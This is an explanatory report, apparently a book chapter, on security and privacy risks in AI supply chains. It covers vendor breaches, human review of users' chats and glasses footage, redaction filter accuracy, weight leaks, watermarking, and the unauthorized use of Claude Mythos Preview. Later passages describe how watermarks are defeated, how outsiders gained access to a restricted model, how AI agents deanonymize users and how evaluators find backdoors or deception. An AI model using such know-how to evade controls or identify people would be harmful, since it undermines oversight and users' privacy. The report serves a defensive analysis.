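Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. A company spokesman confirmed the pause and said Meta was investigating, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga. Anthropic declined to comment, though GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* describes it as reviewing its possible exposure. Google doesn't seem to have commented publicly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed Google as a Mercor customer in July.

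Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause, which was reportedly still in force in July, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

Workers had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). One of them, Ananthula v. Mercor, accuses the company of negligence and of violating the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American law covering background checks, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld. Beyond the breach, plaintiffs allege that Mercor gave clients data from monitoring workers' computers and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor "strongly" disputes what it calls speculative claims.

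The suits may never go to trial. Mercor's agreement with its workers requires disputes to go to private arbitration, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm recruiting clients for individual arbitration claims. If the courts enforce that clause, the workers would lose much of the leverage of a class action. Reports on Mercor's November funding round by SiliconANGLE, NDTV and CNA don't mention the breach, a ruling or a settlement.

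Investors don't seem to have been deterred. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at twice its October 2025 valuation, with money from Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子. Brendan Foody, its co-chief executive, said gross sales had reached $250 million in the latest month and the number of customers had more than doubled in a year to over 100, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026).

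The clients may have stayed because they really did lose very little, as Mercor says, or because they couldn't easily replace it. An investor in the November round told Riley that Mercor had built "something hard to replicate" through years of work with the labs. Either way, developers can't count on the fear of losing business to keep a vendor careful.

The next breach could also affect many more kinds of company. Mercor's fundraising documents list three financial companies, Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl, as customers, according to 茄子. Mercor expects that by 2028 it will earn more revenue from AI start-ups and large companies combined than from the AI labs.

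### When a competitor buys the vendor

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in a deal that valued the company at about $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder and chief executive, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale AI's other clients then had to decide whether to keep sending training data to a company nearly half owned by a competitor.

Within days, Reuters reported that Google, then Scale AI's largest customer, planned to cut ties. OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale AI, a process it had begun before the deal. Scale AI said it would stay independent and protect its customers' data.

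The clients had reason to worry even if Scale AI kept that promise. A contract can forbid Scale AI from showing Google's files to Meta, and access controls can help enforce the ban. But an executive will still remember which kinds of data Google was buying, how much it paid and which projects had gone badly. Employees who change jobs create the same problem at any company, but a vendor's senior staff may know the plans of several competing labs.

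OpenAI and Google may have continued some work with Scale AI after their break with the company, or resumed it later. In October 2026, Reuters still named both among the clients served by freelancers on Scale AI's Outlier platform, though its list may have included past clients.

A competitor can also benefit from a shared vendor without buying a stake in it. Micro1 can sell some of its data to several customers at once, with a gross margin of 80–90%, according to a TechCrunch report that Inc. Russia summarised in August 2026. Critics say that selling ready-made data to Chinese developers helps Chinese models catch up with American ones. Ali Ansari, Micro1's founder, says his company doesn't sell to Chinese model developers but that some of its competitors do.

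A vendor that sells the same dataset to several competing labs is not leaking data, because it owns the dataset. A lab can prevent these sales by paying extra for exclusive rights.

### One vendor or several?

Using more vendors reduces how much a developer loses in any one breach, but gives attackers more places to break in. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are five labs and each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any given year. The 5% is invented, and the example assumes that a breach at one vendor doesn't make a breach at another more likely.

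| Arrangement | Chance that a particular lab is hit in a year | Chance that all five labs are hit in the same year | What a lab loses in one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five labs share one vendor | 5% | 5% | Everything it gave to vendors |
| Each lab has a vendor of its own | 5% | About 1 in 3 million | Everything it gave to vendors |
| All five labs split their work equally among the same five vendors | 23% | 23% | One-fifth of what it gave to vendors |

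The 23% is the chance that at least one of five vendors has a breach (1 − 0.95⁵). A lab loses an average of 5% of its material per year in all three arrangements. With one vendor, it usually loses nothing and occasionally loses everything, while with five it has smaller losses more often.

The real market looks most like the last row, since the biggest vendors serve many of the same labs. Almost any serious breach will affect several competitors. A large vendor is also a more attractive target, because a thief can get several labs' material in one place and compare it. But a large vendor can afford better security than a small one, so its chance of a breach could be higher or lower than 5%.

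The assumption that breaches are independent is the weakest part of the example. If all five vendors automatically install the same malicious update, a single attack can reach all of them, and spreading the work among them gains the lab little. Such an attack can happen more than once, as it did at LiteLLM. After March, its programmers separated the steps of their release system and started signing releases so that users could check where a file came from. On 21 October 2026, attackers got into the system again, and it built, signed and published a malicious version, according to LiteLLM (2026). The signature correctly showed that the file came from LiteLLM, but the file contained malware that steals credentials. A developer should find out which software its five vendors have in common before counting them as five separate risks.

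Splitting work among several vendors works best for large quantities of routine training data. One-fifth of a set of a million labelled images is worth much less to a competitor than the whole set, and the developer can move its work elsewhere if one vendor has a breach or a rival developer buys it.

Splitting work among several vendors works badly for anything that every vendor would need in full. If a developer gives the same confidential guideline to five vendors instead of one, the chance that it leaks in a given year rises from 5% to 23%. The developer should give such documents to one carefully vetted vendor, or give each vendor only the part it needs. The same applies to access to an unreleased model. Data vendors don't need the model weights, since annotators can do their work by sending prompts to the model.

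Secret test tasks should also stay with a single vendor, preferably one that doesn't sell training data on the same subject. Otherwise the people who wrote the test may later write similar examples for a competitor's model, inflating its score.

Spreading work on users' private conversations across several vendors doesn't reduce the expected number of people whose data leaks, and it gives the developer more companies to supervise. The developer can protect these users better by having annotators work on its own platform, so that the vendor never holds a copy. Mercor says its breach exposed little client information because clients worked this way. An annotator can still photograph the screen, but an intruder in the vendor's systems will find much less to download.

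## What do human reviewers see of users' private lives?

Developers routinely show users' chats, photos and videos to human reviewers to improve their products, and many of those reviewers work for outside companies. A stranger can therefore read a user's private conversation without a leak or theft. Some of what reviewers see is as intimate as the leaked Roomba images.

### Why developers use real conversations

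Questions that annotators are paid to invent are a poor guide to what people really ask a chatbot, because users leave out context, change the subject and bring up problems that nobody at the company thought of. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers check whether answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for Google's models to learn from. For products with cameras, someone usually has to watch and label footage before a model can learn to recognise what it shows.

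Developers also have people read chats to investigate abuse, fix technical faults and deal with legal matters, even if the user has opted out of AI training.

Human review is older than chatbots. In 2019, Bloomberg, the Belgian broadcaster VRT and The Guardian reported that people were listening to recordings from Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. Apple suspended its reviews and later restarted them only for users who agreed.

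### What users have agreed to

OpenAI uses chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans to improve its models unless the user opts out. It does not use chats from business and education accounts by default. Under OpenAI's policy for consumer services, its staff and "trusted service providers" may read chats to improve its models. OpenAI says it logs all such access and gives its authorised staff privacy training first.

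The opt-out covers only new conversations. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if they click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer in it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Someone who clicks thumbs down on a bad answer to a medical question may unintentionally let OpenAI train on everything they wrote earlier in the chat. OpenAI doesn't train on "temporary chats", though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

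Google calls the setting Keep Activity. Turning it off stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, but they may still read some to protect Google, its users or the public. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Feedback is also an exception here, because it can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats.

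Anthropic told the news site 404 Media that people review chats only from users whose "Help improve our AI models" setting is on, and that it removes account identifiers such as email addresses before review, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. Reports disagree about whether users must turn the setting on themselves. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* describes users as having opted in, while Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes an opt-out. The difference matters because many people never change a default.

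Meta's policies also allow human review. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them see some when they work on personalizing its AI. Contractors had told reporters that they saw unredacted personal data in chats with Meta's AI. One sexually explicit chat contained enough detail for a journalist to find the user's Facebook profile within minutes, according to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*.

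OpenAI and Google both advise people not to enter anything sensitive that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is hard to follow for someone who wants help with an illness or a divorce. It also doesn't protect the other people a user writes about, such as a husband or wife, who never agreed to any policy.

### Footage from Meta's glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses take photos, record video and answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that annotators in Nairobi were watching some of the footage. The annotators worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that Meta paid to label the footage.

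The workers said they had seen bank cards and people having sex, using the toilet and undressing. One described a video in which a man put his glasses on a bedside table and his wife came in and undressed, apparently unaware of the camera. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate moments* quotes another worker on the people in such videos: "I don't think they know, because if they knew, they wouldn't be recording."

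Workers who labelled footage from Meta's glasses could see faces, bodies and personal documents, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. If Meta used software to blur faces, it did not hide all of them. The workers had no way to flag a video they thought someone had recorded without consent, and they risked their jobs if they refused to label it.

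Under Meta's privacy policy, wearers who opt in to sharing data for AI training allow Meta's AI systems to process their footage. The Next Web notes that the policy contains little about the people who watch it. A small light on the frame shows bystanders that the camera is on, but not that someone in Kenya may later see the video. The woman filmed in the bedroom couldn't have consented through her husband's settings, even if he had read the whole policy.

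Less than two months after the report, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, and the workers got six days' notice. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, but wouldn't say which. Sama said it was surprised and disappointed, and that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers who had spoken out and was really enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta has not responded to that allegation.

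The newspaper report probably played a part, given the timing, but Meta's motive is unclear. Meta may have wanted to punish the workers, or to distance itself from an operation that regulators had started asking about, as HapaKenya suggests. Sama's work may also have been poor, though Meta has given no example.

Sama's confidentiality agreements discouraged workers from talking about what they saw, which protected users from gossip but also kept users from learning about the reviews. The workers who spoke anyway described what they had seen, whereas the freelancers in the Roomba case posted the actual pictures. A vendor that treats both as the same offence will find it harder to learn from its staff that it is handling footage it should never have received.

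Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March. It called the report "concerning" and asked how Meta processes, stores and reviews data from the glasses. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative. Neither regulator appears to have published findings. In the United States, the Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action accusing Meta of false advertising for marketing the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you".

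### Project Lily

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on evidence including instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and several real prompts. To protect its sources, the article didn't quote the prompts.

A reviewer chooses a task from a dashboard and sees what a real user wrote, sometimes the whole conversation. The reviewer sums up in a sentence what the user wanted, then compares four possible answers from ChatGPT. The reviewer scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and has to explain the choice in writing. Under the guides, answers should be warm but not sycophantic, and shouldn't make ChatGPT sound like a person.

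The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt. ChatGPT can save facts about a user, called memories, to draw on in later chats. The summary gives an overview of what the user has asked for before and, in some cases, where they live. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found that about 35% of memories contained something more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The rest are harmless on their own, but a summary shows the same reviewer details from separate conversations.

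Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably didn't imagine a contractor would analyse their conversations.

According to the same reporting, OpenAI recruits some of the reviewers through Crossing Hurdles, the recruiter that led Katya to Mercor, and pays them through Mercor. One Project Lily contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour. Mercor confirmed its data breach less than six months before the article appeared, but nothing in the coverage suggests that it exposed Project Lily chats.

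OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a program that removes personal details, before contractors see them. It acknowledged that some details still get through, and the guides tell reviewers to escalate any task that contains personal information. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company didn't answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website that mentions human review to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* confirmed that this notice was at least two years old.

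OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but in a place where few users would have seen it. A notice beside the training setting would reach more of them. OpenAI changed its help page about opting out after the article appeared, but the new text didn't mention human readers either, according to Tom's Hardware.

There may also be more than "hundreds" of readers. One internal document indicated that some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, though it's unclear how many of those projects use real chats. That article summarises a second 404 Media investigation, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which found that OpenAI's contractors had lost work because they used AI to do it. On a project like Lily, contractors who did this could be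 pasting users' chats into another company's chatbot.

Another contractor, who has trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. When a reviewer does that with a real conversation, the user loses some privacy and the developer gets nothing useful.

### How automatic redaction works

Developers use software to remove personal details from users' chats. Millions of chats are too many to process by hand, and the people doing it would have to read them all first. In April 2026 OpenAI released a version of one such tool, Privacy Filter, that anyone can download.

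The filter splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses the surrounding text to estimate whether each token belongs to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates such as birthdays, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It also estimates whether the token begins, continues or ends an identifier, or is a whole identifier. Eight categories with four positions each, plus a label for ordinary text, make 33 possible labels.

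The program then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the text as a whole. This rules out impossible sequences, such as one that marks the end of a phone number but not its start. Finally, it replaces each identifier with a marker such as "private person".

In an example from OpenAI, a filter is applied to an email from Maya Chen to Jordan about a product launch. It masks both names, the launch date, a file number, and Maya's email address and phone number. It leaves the subject line, "Q2 Planning Follow-Up", and the rest of the message. A reviewer could still judge whether a chatbot had improved the email, but a colleague of Maya's might also recognise it.

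Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it catches, and precision is the share of the text it masks that really was an identifier. A filter that masked every word would have perfect recall, but nobody could rate the conversation afterwards. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

OpenAI's announcement gives the filter an F1 score of 97.43% on a large set of artificial texts, after corrections to errors in the test. Its recall, the share of identifiers it caught, was 98.08%. Recall was much lower on harder material in the model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the filter, at 79.5% on legal and medical questions and 58.4% on identifiers with no surrounding words to explain what they were.

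Even a small error rate adds up over many chats. A filter that catches 97% of identifiers misses 30,000 in every million. The table compares this with OpenAI's own results. The last column shows the chance that the filter misses at least one identifier in a conversation containing ten, assuming it is equally likely to miss each one, whether or not it missed the others. At 97%, that chance is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

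| Test | Identifiers caught | Missed per million | Chance of missing at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main test, corrected | 98.08% | 19,200 | 18% |
| Worked example | 97% | 30,000 | 26% |
| Legal and medical questions | 79.5% | 205,000 | 90% |
| Identifiers with no explanation | 58.4% | 416,000 | More than 99% |

These figures are approximate because OpenAI counted tokens, and one identifier can contain several. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a filter that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time. Fewer conversations will therefore contain a mistake than the table suggests, but some people will get almost no protection. OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions.

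The filter catches some categories of personal information much less reliably than others. In OpenAI's tests, it caught only 41% of addresses when a clue came directly before them, and 21% when there was no clue. For names, the figures were 99% and 89%.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found similar weaknesses in an independent test of the public version on 32 sets of text in 14 languages. Recall was between 70% and 85% on most of the sets designed to test the removal of personal details, but only 49% on English financial documents. The filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers, which have a regular format, and worst on names and postal addresses.

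Uppala also reports F1 scores of only 4% on Arabic script and 3% on Cyrillic. Those scores probably exaggerate the problem, because they come from a general test of finding names in which many names may belong to public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. Even languages in Latin script averaged only 21% on that test. In OpenAI's own artificial test, the filter caught 86% of identifiers in Arabic and 89% in Russian.

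None of these results measures how many personal details reach the reviewers on Project Lily. OpenAI uses a version of the filter with additional training, and such training can help a lot. When OpenAI trained the public version on a tenth of the legal and medical examples, recall rose from 79.5% to 96%. OpenAI has not published a count of the identifiers that remain in a random sample of the chats reviewers receive, which would be the relevant test.

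The definition of an identifier also affects the score. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) presents a newer detector that caught 95% of driving licence numbers under one set of labels and 60% under another, on the same examples. A developer that reports a single accuracy figure should therefore explain what the filter was meant to detect.

### Why a text without identifiers can still reveal its author

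Even a filter that removed everything it was designed to remove would leave details that could help identify someone. Suppose a user in a city of one million people mentions that she is a vet, has twins and cycles to work. If one resident in 2,000 is a vet, 500 people fit. If one in 50 of those vets has twins, ten people remain, and if one in ten of them cycles to work, only one does. These proportions are invented, and real traits often go together, but each new detail usually shrinks the group. None of the three details fits Privacy Filter's eight categories, and a filter that removed all such details would leave little for a reviewer to assess.

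Researchers have known for decades that a few personal details can identify someone. An early study, cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), found that a postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. But finding a person from scattered remarks in ordinary text used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues showed that an AI agent can do it in minutes, for $1 to $4 per person.

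Researchers took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, had a model summarise what each user had written, and gave each summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest.

People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than the average user. A second test used interviews about AI, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and got nine right, as far as the researchers could tell. That is 27% of those it tried, but only 7% of the 125 scientists in the collection.

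Chat logs can also reveal who wrote them, even when the obvious identifiers are masked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from a group of at most 12 people. An agent combined clues from different parts of the logs and correctly named one member of the group. One success in such a small group is weak evidence of how often this would work.

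A model can also narrow down who someone is without naming them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed every explicit statement about users' demographics from their chats. A model still inferred users' country with an F1 score of 86% and their gender with a score of 76%, usually from the first 5% of their messages. Sometimes the language a person writes in is enough to identify them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) left everything not in English out of one collection of coding chats, because so few people had written in other languages that they would have been trivial to identify.

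Contractors paid to rate answers have little reason to look for the person who asked, and most of them probably never try. The risk is greater if the reviewer knows the user, or if someone steals a large collection of chats. At the prices Lermen and colleagues report, a thief could run the search on 1,000 people for $1,000 to $4,000, then focus on those with something to hide.

Developers can reduce this risk by showing reviewers less personal information. A reviewer checking whether an answer uses too many emojis doesn't need to know where the user lives or what they asked last month. OpenAI could leave out the memories summary unless the task depends on it.

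## How have weights and restricted models escaped from partners?

A partner needs the whole file of weights to run a model, so a developer can't withhold part of it the way it can remove a name from a chat before a contractor reads it. The developer can either hand over the file or keep it and let the partner send questions to the model. In each of the three cases below, outsiders got hold of a model through a partner. The developer's ability to respond depended largely on whether the partner had the weights or could only send questions.

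| Case | What the partner had | What outsiders got | Could the developer cut them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers had the weights | The weights | No |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | A customer had a compressed copy of the weights | The compressed copy | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor had access through a vendor's systems | Use of the model | Yes, once it knew |

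### Two leaks of weights

In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers. Someone then published the complete model, including the weights, on BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share it with others. Meta could not stop the sharing by shutting down one server, because the copies were on the downloaders' own computers.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) blame such escapes on a combination of human error, technical error and inadequate protection. They cite a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, in which the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised the company for distributing LLaMA without restricting access to the underlying model.

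The RUSI paper classes the leak as "accidental exposure". It was accidental for Meta, but whoever uploaded the file presumably did so on purpose. Approving each researcher was a weak defence because a single leak was enough to make the model public. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file or losing it to a hacker. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a leak can be likely when many people have the file, even if the developer trusts each of them.

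The second leak came from a customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to VentureBeat. An anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. People who tried the model noticed that it was unusually good and used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. One researcher guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a Mistral model whose weights had been rounded.

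Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. To start working with a few customers quickly, Mistral had built it from Llama 2, a later Meta model whose weights anyone could download. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee.

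Mistral apparently had no plans to get the file taken down. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch joked on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral could treat the leak lightly because it gave away some of its models anyway and said it had made good progress since training this one. Even so, the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most of the tests that users ran. A company that makes its money selling access to its models would have lost much more from such a leak.

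Rounding also made the 70-billion-weight model easier to share. Within days another user had converted the leaked file back to an unrounded format. Converting it can't restore the lost precision, but it can make the model easier to train further.

### What a watermark can and cannot do

A watermark in a model's weights is a hidden pattern that lets the developer identify a particular copy. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it led the company to the customer.

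In one simple method, the developer could use a secret key to choose 10,000 of the model's billions of weights before sending out a copy. It would move each of them very slightly up or down, in a pattern that differs from customer to customer. The changes would be too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. If a copy later turned up online, the developer would compare those 10,000 weights with its original and count how many had moved in the direction set by each customer's pattern.

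The developer can use the count to identify the customer even if someone has altered the file. For a customer whose copy did not leak, about 5,000 of the 10,000 weights will match by chance, with a standard deviation of 50. If rounding and further training have scrambled 80% of the leaker's pattern, the 2,000 intact weights still match, and so do about half of the other 8,000, for a total of about 6,000. That is 20 standard deviations above the number expected by chance, so the developer can be confident whose copy it was.

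The method works only if every recipient gets a differently marked copy. Even then, two customers could compare their files and average them, which would weaken both patterns. A thief could also keep changing the weights until the pattern disappeared, though this might make the model worse.

Even a perfect watermark identifies only which copy leaked. If 200 employees could open the file, the customer would need its own access records to find out which of them leaked it. If a hacker stole the file, the watermark would identify the customer it was stolen from.

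A watermark also doesn't stop a leaked model from working. Mistral could trace its model to a customer, but people could keep downloading and running it. A watermark is useful mainly before a leak, because an employee who knows about it may decide not to risk leaking the model. After a leak, the developer can use it to work out whom to question or sue, and whom not to trust with the next model.

Hurel and colleagues list output watermarking, a different technique, among the defences against model theft. It puts a pattern in the text a model writes. The pattern could help show that a competitor had trained a model on that text, but it wouldn't show which customer had leaked a file of weights.

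### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and offered it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Mozilla said it used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

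Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The statement did not confirm that the report was true.

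Bloomberg reported the other details. The group met in a private Discord chat and liked to try out unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with a guess about where Anthropic had put the model. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. Bloomberg also reported that the intruders came in through a vendor's systems and did not break into Anthropic's own infrastructure (Underhill, 2026, *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*).

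Members of the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that they could use the model, since it is much harder to fake than a screenshot. The evidence about what they did with the model is weaker. Bloomberg reported that they had not used it for cyberattacks, but the claim that they only wanted to explore it rests on their own account.

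Neither Anthropic's statement nor Bloomberg's reporting, as these articles describe it, suggests that anyone copied the weights, although some headlines called the incident a leak of the model. The group could use the model only while it was running on someone else's servers, so Anthropic had options that Meta lacked with LLaMA. It could shut the group out by closing the contractor's access or moving the model. If it had kept records of the group's requests, it could also find out what they had asked and warn the maker of any software in which they had found a flaw.

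A developer can cut off access only after it notices the problem. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access at the time of publication. Anthropic's reference to "a report" may mean the company first heard about the group from journalists.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that something like this was "bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to the model. But the unauthorized access reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so a developer that counts only the people at its chosen customers will underestimate how many could let an outsider in.

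Lindner also concluded that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China must already have done so. He offered no direct evidence. The worry is reasonable, because spies would have had no reason to show reporters what they had done, but we can't infer from the ease of a break-in who else has managed one.

Underhill recommends giving contractors permissions that expire, isolating preview models from other systems, and making the models' locations hard to predict. An unpredictable location helps, but developers shouldn't rely on it, because people who know the location can share it. Checking on every request whether the account is allowed to use that model is safer, because an outsider who guessed the location still couldn't use the model.

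### How much access should outside evaluators get?

Evaluators pose a harder security problem than most partners because a developer wants them to find everything wrong with a model. Seeing more of the model helps them do this, but it also increases how much they could lose or steal.

Hurel and colleagues examined this trade-off in three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers, evaluators and security companies. Google supported the project and has an interest in the outcome, because it decides how much access evaluators get to its own models. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

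The paper uses three levels of access from earlier work by Charnock and colleagues. At AL1, or "black-box" access, evaluators send prompts to the model and read its answers. At AL2, or "grey-box" access, they can also see some of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may be able to train it further on their own examples. At AL3, or "white-box" access, they can examine everything, including the weights and the training data.

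Black-box tests can miss a lot, because evaluators have time for only a limited number of prompts and their assumptions affect which ones they try. They would probably miss a backdoor, for example. With AL2 access, evaluators can test whether a little extra training, which an attacker might also try, would make the model drop its refusals. With AL3 access, they can look inside the model for the cause of a behaviour instead of having to guess it from the answers.

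Each extra piece of information could also help someone copy the model. For example, a list of probabilities reveals more than a single answer, so a thief could train an imitation with fewer queries. Even AL1 access carries some risk. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. The allegation concerned misuse of OpenAI's ordinary API, not a break-in.

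RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. "High" means the harm would be much harder to cause without that access, "medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table below gives part of the matrix, with a dash where RUSI gives no rating.

| What the evaluator gets | Level | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Exposing it by accident | Using access after it should have ended |
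|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | AL1–2 | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Permission to read the model's internals | AL2–3 | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Permission to change the internals | AL2–3 | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | AL2–3 | – | High | Medium | High | – |
| Test data and results | AL1–2 | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Servers and hardware | AL2–3 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

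Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model to be the riskiest kind of access overall. Someone who alters the weights can remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. The change affects everyone who later uses that version, whereas a prompt that gets around the safeguards works only in the conversation where it is used.

Test results carry a high risk of accidental exposure, even though an evaluator needs only AL1 access to produce them. A report on which prompts defeated a model's safeguards may be only a few pages long, and it would save an attacker a great deal of work. If a developer lets such reports circulate by email, keeping the weights to itself provides only partial protection.

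The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the paper calls them "indicative". It also acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. None of the real incidents it describes involves an evaluation company stealing a model. The closest is LLaMA, which the paper says Meta shared with researchers for safety and security work. Developers can use the matrix as a checklist of threats, but not to estimate how likely each one is.

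A developer can ease this trade-off by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting evaluators examine them there, in an environment that blocks file exports. Hurel and colleagues recommend such environments, along with records of each session and login details that expire automatically. They make the developer responsible for all the technical measures, and both sides responsible for the contracts and most of the procedures. For instance, evaluators need rules for storing their transcripts, which may contain attack instructions that the model wrote during a test.

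Evaluators who work on the developer's computers depend on the developer for enough computing power and the right software, and the developer may be able to watch their tests. If it can see the questions, it could train its next model to pass them, so an environment that keeps the weights safe may not be suitable for an independent test. The developer should agree in advance which records it will keep and who may read them.

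Many tests don't require deep access. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, evaluators mainly need to use it without its normal safeguards, as AISI did with OpenAI's models. They need access to its internals to learn whether it has a hidden backdoor or why it deceived someone. A developer can offer use without safeguards fairly widely and limit access to internals to a few evaluators with good security.

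Developers and evaluators don't yet agree on how much is enough. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for such access and report that developers decide case by case. If developers are too cautious, outsiders will test their models less thoroughly, and the public will have to rely more on what the developers say about themselves.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Intruders got into Fireworks AI's systems twice in October 2026. The company runs models for other companies and lets them train their own. It has more than 10,000 customers, including Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers.

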